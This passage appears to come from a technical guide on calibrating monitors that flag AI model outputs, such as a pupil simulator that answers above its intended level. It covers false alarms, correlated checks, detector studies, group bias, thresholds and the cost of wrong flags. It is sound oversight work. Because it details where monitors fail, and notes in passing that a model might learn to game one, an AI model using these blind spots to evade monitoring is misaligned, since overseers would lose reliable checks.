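The operator of a pupil simulator could reasonably act on these alarms, but an operator looking for rare, dangerous replies could not. For half of the public model's alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% without lowering the catch rate.

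False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a lesson has 26 acceptable replies and the monitor's errors are independent, a 1% false alarm rate per reply produces at least one false alarm in 23% of such lessons. Requiring two flags before acting would lower this to about 3%, but the monitor would then miss lessons with a single leak.

Researchers have measured the errors of AI-text detectors on large samples. These detectors also rely on style, though they judge who wrote a text, not how able the writer is. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on essays that applicants to an American master's program wrote before ChatGPT was available. At a strict setting, it flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of each year's essays. Because each applicant submitted several essays, 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one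 flagged. At the loosest setting, the figures rose to 1.0% to 1.6% of essays and 4.7% to 6.8% of applicants.

### When a second check repeats the first one's mistakes

An operator can send every alarm to a second check. If this check has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first one's, it confirms 810 of the 900 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,990 false ones. Of the remaining alarms, 89% are real, but the operator misses 90 more violations.

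If the second check clears only half of the false alarms, 4,995 remain and 14% of the remaining alarms are real. If it clears none of them and misses 10% of the violations, the share falls to 7.5%, slightly worse than with no second check.

Two checks that use the same style features are likely to make the same mistakes. A readability formula and a count of long words would both flag the physics pupil's wrong but acceptable answer about falling balls because it contains long words, while a check of the answer's content would clear it.

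*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on research abstracts and AI rewrites of them. Both tended to give higher scores to texts with more long words and academic vocabulary. Their verdicts agreed moderately, at 0.54 on recent abstracts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that agreement may come from both detectors responding to vocabulary, so a flag from both is weaker evidence than two independent flags would be.

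Reading a model's activations does not guarantee independent errors either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of false claims when they answered in text, and on 9.1% when probes read their activations. The rate was lower with probes because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for text). If the false alarms in the example had a correlation of 0.28, the second check would repeat about 29% of them, and 22% of the remaining alarms would be real.

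Checks that work differently can come much closer to independence. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used two detectors to estimate how many webpages contain AI-generated text. One is a version of Pangram trained on labelled examples, and the other compares how predictable the text is to two language models. The two detectors' false alarms overlapped about as often as chance predicts. The researchers did not count a newer Pangram detector as a separate reading because its errors were too strongly correlated with those of the first Pangram detector.

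A human reviewer can also make the same errors as a monitor. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance* (Bhushan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), two researchers labelled trainee tutors' short answers as human-written or model-written. Their guide listed misspellings, for example, as a sign of a human and quotation marks around the whole answer as a sign of a model. A classifier using 13 style features based on the same guide matched their labels 77% of the time, compared with 70% for GPTZero. The classifier may have an advantage because it uses the same signs as the labellers, and the labels can't be checked because nobody knows who really wrote the answers. Similarly, a reviewer who asks only whether Raphael "sounds like a third-grader" may confirm a style monitor's mistakes.

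### Telling permitted help from forbidden help

A monitor for over-competence has to distinguish acceptable skill from too much. Scientific conferences face a similar problem when they let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can tell polished reviews from AI-written ones. They had language models polish 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and write other reviews of the same papers. The table shows the share of reviews that each commercial detector labelled "AI" in the harder of their two tests, which used more models and prompts.

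| Type of review | Allowed? | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | Yes | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | Yes | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by AI from a person's main points | No | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by AI from the paper and a basic prompt | No | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The detectors did well at the extremes, but about 3% of reviewers who followed the rules would be wrongly accused. NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer wrote their own review and had AI polish it, a 3% rate would mean about 2,250 wrongful accusations. The risk also depended on which model polished the review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model.

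Even if a conference banned AI altogether and penalised reviews labelled "mixed", Pangram would still classify 74.7% of the polished reviews as human.

The study also tested free detectors that output a score, which let the researchers choose the threshold. They set it so that each detector flagged none of the human-written reviews in a calibration set. The best of these detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, then flagged 0.2% of other human reviews but 4.6% of polished ones. The calibration set contained no polished reviews, which were the acceptable texts that were hardest to classify. For Raphael, the equivalent cases are replies in which he borrows correctly because the teacher has just dictated the steps. A developer who calibrates only on his unaided work will probably get too many false alarms when teachers help him.

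A developer also can't measure a false-positive rate until somebody has decided exactly which outputs are acceptable. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content of reviews, and discarded any polished review that had grown by more than a quarter. With looser prompts, the models sometimes added points of their own, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews "AI". Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of abstracts and make it sound more human, without limiting it to grammar. Pangram flagged 64% of these rewrites for abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% for those from 2023–25. The two studies used different texts and models, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference between their results.

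Small changes in a model's instructions can also make detection much worse. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) asked three chatbots to identify AI-written answers to computing questions. The chatbots caught 92% to 100% of ordinary AI answers. After the researchers added a short instruction about style, the chatbots still caught most of GPT-4's answers but only 0% to 16% of Gemini's. Each figure comes from only 25 texts, but the drop for Gemini is too large to be chance.

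The chatbots also raised many false alarms. GPT-4 caught 97% of the ordinary AI answers but labelled 88% of human texts as AI, so its alarms were almost useless for telling who wrote a text. Claude wrongly flagged 28% of the human texts and Gemini 32%.

Newer chatbots are less likely to mistake human writing for AI writing. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* by Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), models from 2024–25 wrongly flagged 36.5% of human texts on average, compared with 3.6% for models from 2026. The AI texts in that study were not written to evade detection, so the improvement may not hold for texts that are.

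### Who gets wrongly flagged

An average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for a particular group. The best-known example is people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven older detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged used more predictable language than the others. After ChatGPT enriched the TOEFL essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though AI had now helped write them.

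More recent evidence is mixed. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. The applicants were seeking admission to a competitive graduate program and may write better English than most test-takers, so the result doesn't rule out a higher rate for beginners.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on documents that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A score of 0.5 therefore means different things on different detectors. Professional editing by native speakers raised one detector's false-positive rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%, which shows that a change of style can move a text across the threshold in either direction. The study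 had no comparison group of native speakers, so these figures don't measure bias against second-language writers.

Other groups may also be at risk of false alarms. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared posts from Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from general forums. A detector flagged 1.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, and the gap remained in texts of equal length. However, the detector dates from 2019, and the researchers inferred who was autistic mainly from the forum.

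A single threshold can also affect subjects differently. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023–25. Some theologians may have used AI, so these may not all be false alarms.

A monitor for over-competence usually reads only the model's words. The user's language could still affect the result, because a model may adapt its style to the user and some monitors read the whole conversation. For example, a teacher who writes in a second language might get more false alarms from Raphael than a native speaker does. Nobody appears to have measured this, so an operator would have to check.

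### Running the monitor

The operator should start with the number of false alarms the next stage can handle. If reviewers can deal with 2,000 false alarms per million acceptable replies, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.2%. As for a probe, the operator sets the threshold on a large sample of acceptable replies from the current model, then tests the threshold on a fresh sample, because the first sample was used to choose it. If 20 of 10,000 fresh replies exceed the threshold, the true rate is probably between 0.12% and 0.31%. Even careful calibration can miss its target. Shiromani and Richter aimed for 5% in their trace audits and got about 8% for some agents.

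Moving the threshold does not always help. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of recent original abstracts it flagged from 15.8% to 14.9%, because few of them scored between those two values. An operator in this position needs a different monitor or a second check.

The next step is to measure the catch rate at the chosen threshold, using labelled violations. A general score such as AUC is not enough. On abstracts from 2013–15, Pangram had an AUC of 0.98 for separating AI-edited versions from originals, but at its threshold it flagged only 64% of the edited versions and none of the originals. GPTZero had an AUC of 0.92 and flagged 38% of the edited versions.

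The operator should then calculate both rates for each topic and group of users, because differences between groups can be lost in an average. An overall false-positive rate of 1% could be 5.5% for a tenth of the users and 0.5% for everyone else. Small groups need extra samples, since 100 acceptable replies with no false alarms are still consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

Flagged replies go to a second check that takes more work and uses different evidence. For Raphael, this check could use an answer key, or a judge model that reads the profile and the teacher's last few messages. Karr and colleagues similarly advise universities to consider a student's drafts and revision history alongside any flag. The first check can be very imprecise if the second is good, as with Anthropic's weapons probe.

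The operator should also review a random sample of unflagged replies, because any violations the monitor missed are among them. The sample will contain more violations when the base rate is higher. With a 9.5% base rate and the monitor from the start of this section, about 1% of unflagged replies exceed the intended level, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten violations.

For the public model, only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged replies are violations, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. But finding none would also be consistent with violations in 0.3% of unflagged replies, or nearly 3,000 in total. In that case the monitor would be catching only 23% of violations instead of 90%. An operator looking for rare violations would learn more by oversampling replies that scored just below the threshold and by adding known violations to the traffic to see whether the monitor catches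 them.

All of these measurements need to be redone when the model changes. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on 38 style features, and it caught at least 97% of the fully AI-written reviews when it had seen examples from the same models. When they left Llama 3.1 70B out of the training data, it caught only 39% to 45% of that model's reviews. When they left out a Qwen model, it wrongly flagged 11.0% of the reviews that Qwen had polished, compared with 4.3% of polished reviews when it had seen every model. A new prompt for Raphael or a new version of the judge model also requires recalibration.

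### What a wrong flag costs

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag.

| Response to a flag | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|
| Log the reply for review | Time for a reviewer or computation for a judge model |
| Hold the reply for a second check | The user waits |
| Ask the model to rewrite the reply | An extra reply, which may be worse than the first |
| Block the reply | A teacher loses a turn of practice, or a security engineer goes without legitimate help |
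| Suspend the user | An innocent person loses access and has to appeal |
| Train the model to avoid such replies | The model may unlearn acceptable behaviour |

A false alarm can do harm even if it only triggers a rewrite. If Raphael's answer of 315 was right for his level, asking the model to try again may prompt it to borrow and answer 295. Training on wrong flags could do more lasting damage because it affects every later conversation, and it could also teach the model to game the monitor.

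An operator can decide whether to act on alarms by comparing the harm from a missed violation with the harm from a wrong flag. The opening example has about 11 false alarms for each real one, so acting on every alarm makes sense only if preventing a violation avoids more than 11 times the harm that a wrongful action causes. That may be true of briefly delaying a reply that could help someone attack a computer system, but it is much less likely to be true of suspending the user. A second, independent check reduces the ratio to about one false alarm for every eight real ones. Even then, suspending a user for each remaining alarm would wrongly suspend about 100 people per million replies if each alarm involved a different person.

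Suspicion can do harm even without a formal penalty. Isley and colleagues studied an admissions office that did not screen essays with detectors or systematically punish AI use. In an experiment, its staff still gave lower ratings to essays they suspected AI had written, even after the researchers controlled for essay quality and GPTZero's result. Showing a teacher or reviewer an unconfirmed flag may therefore influence how they judge the rest of the conversation.
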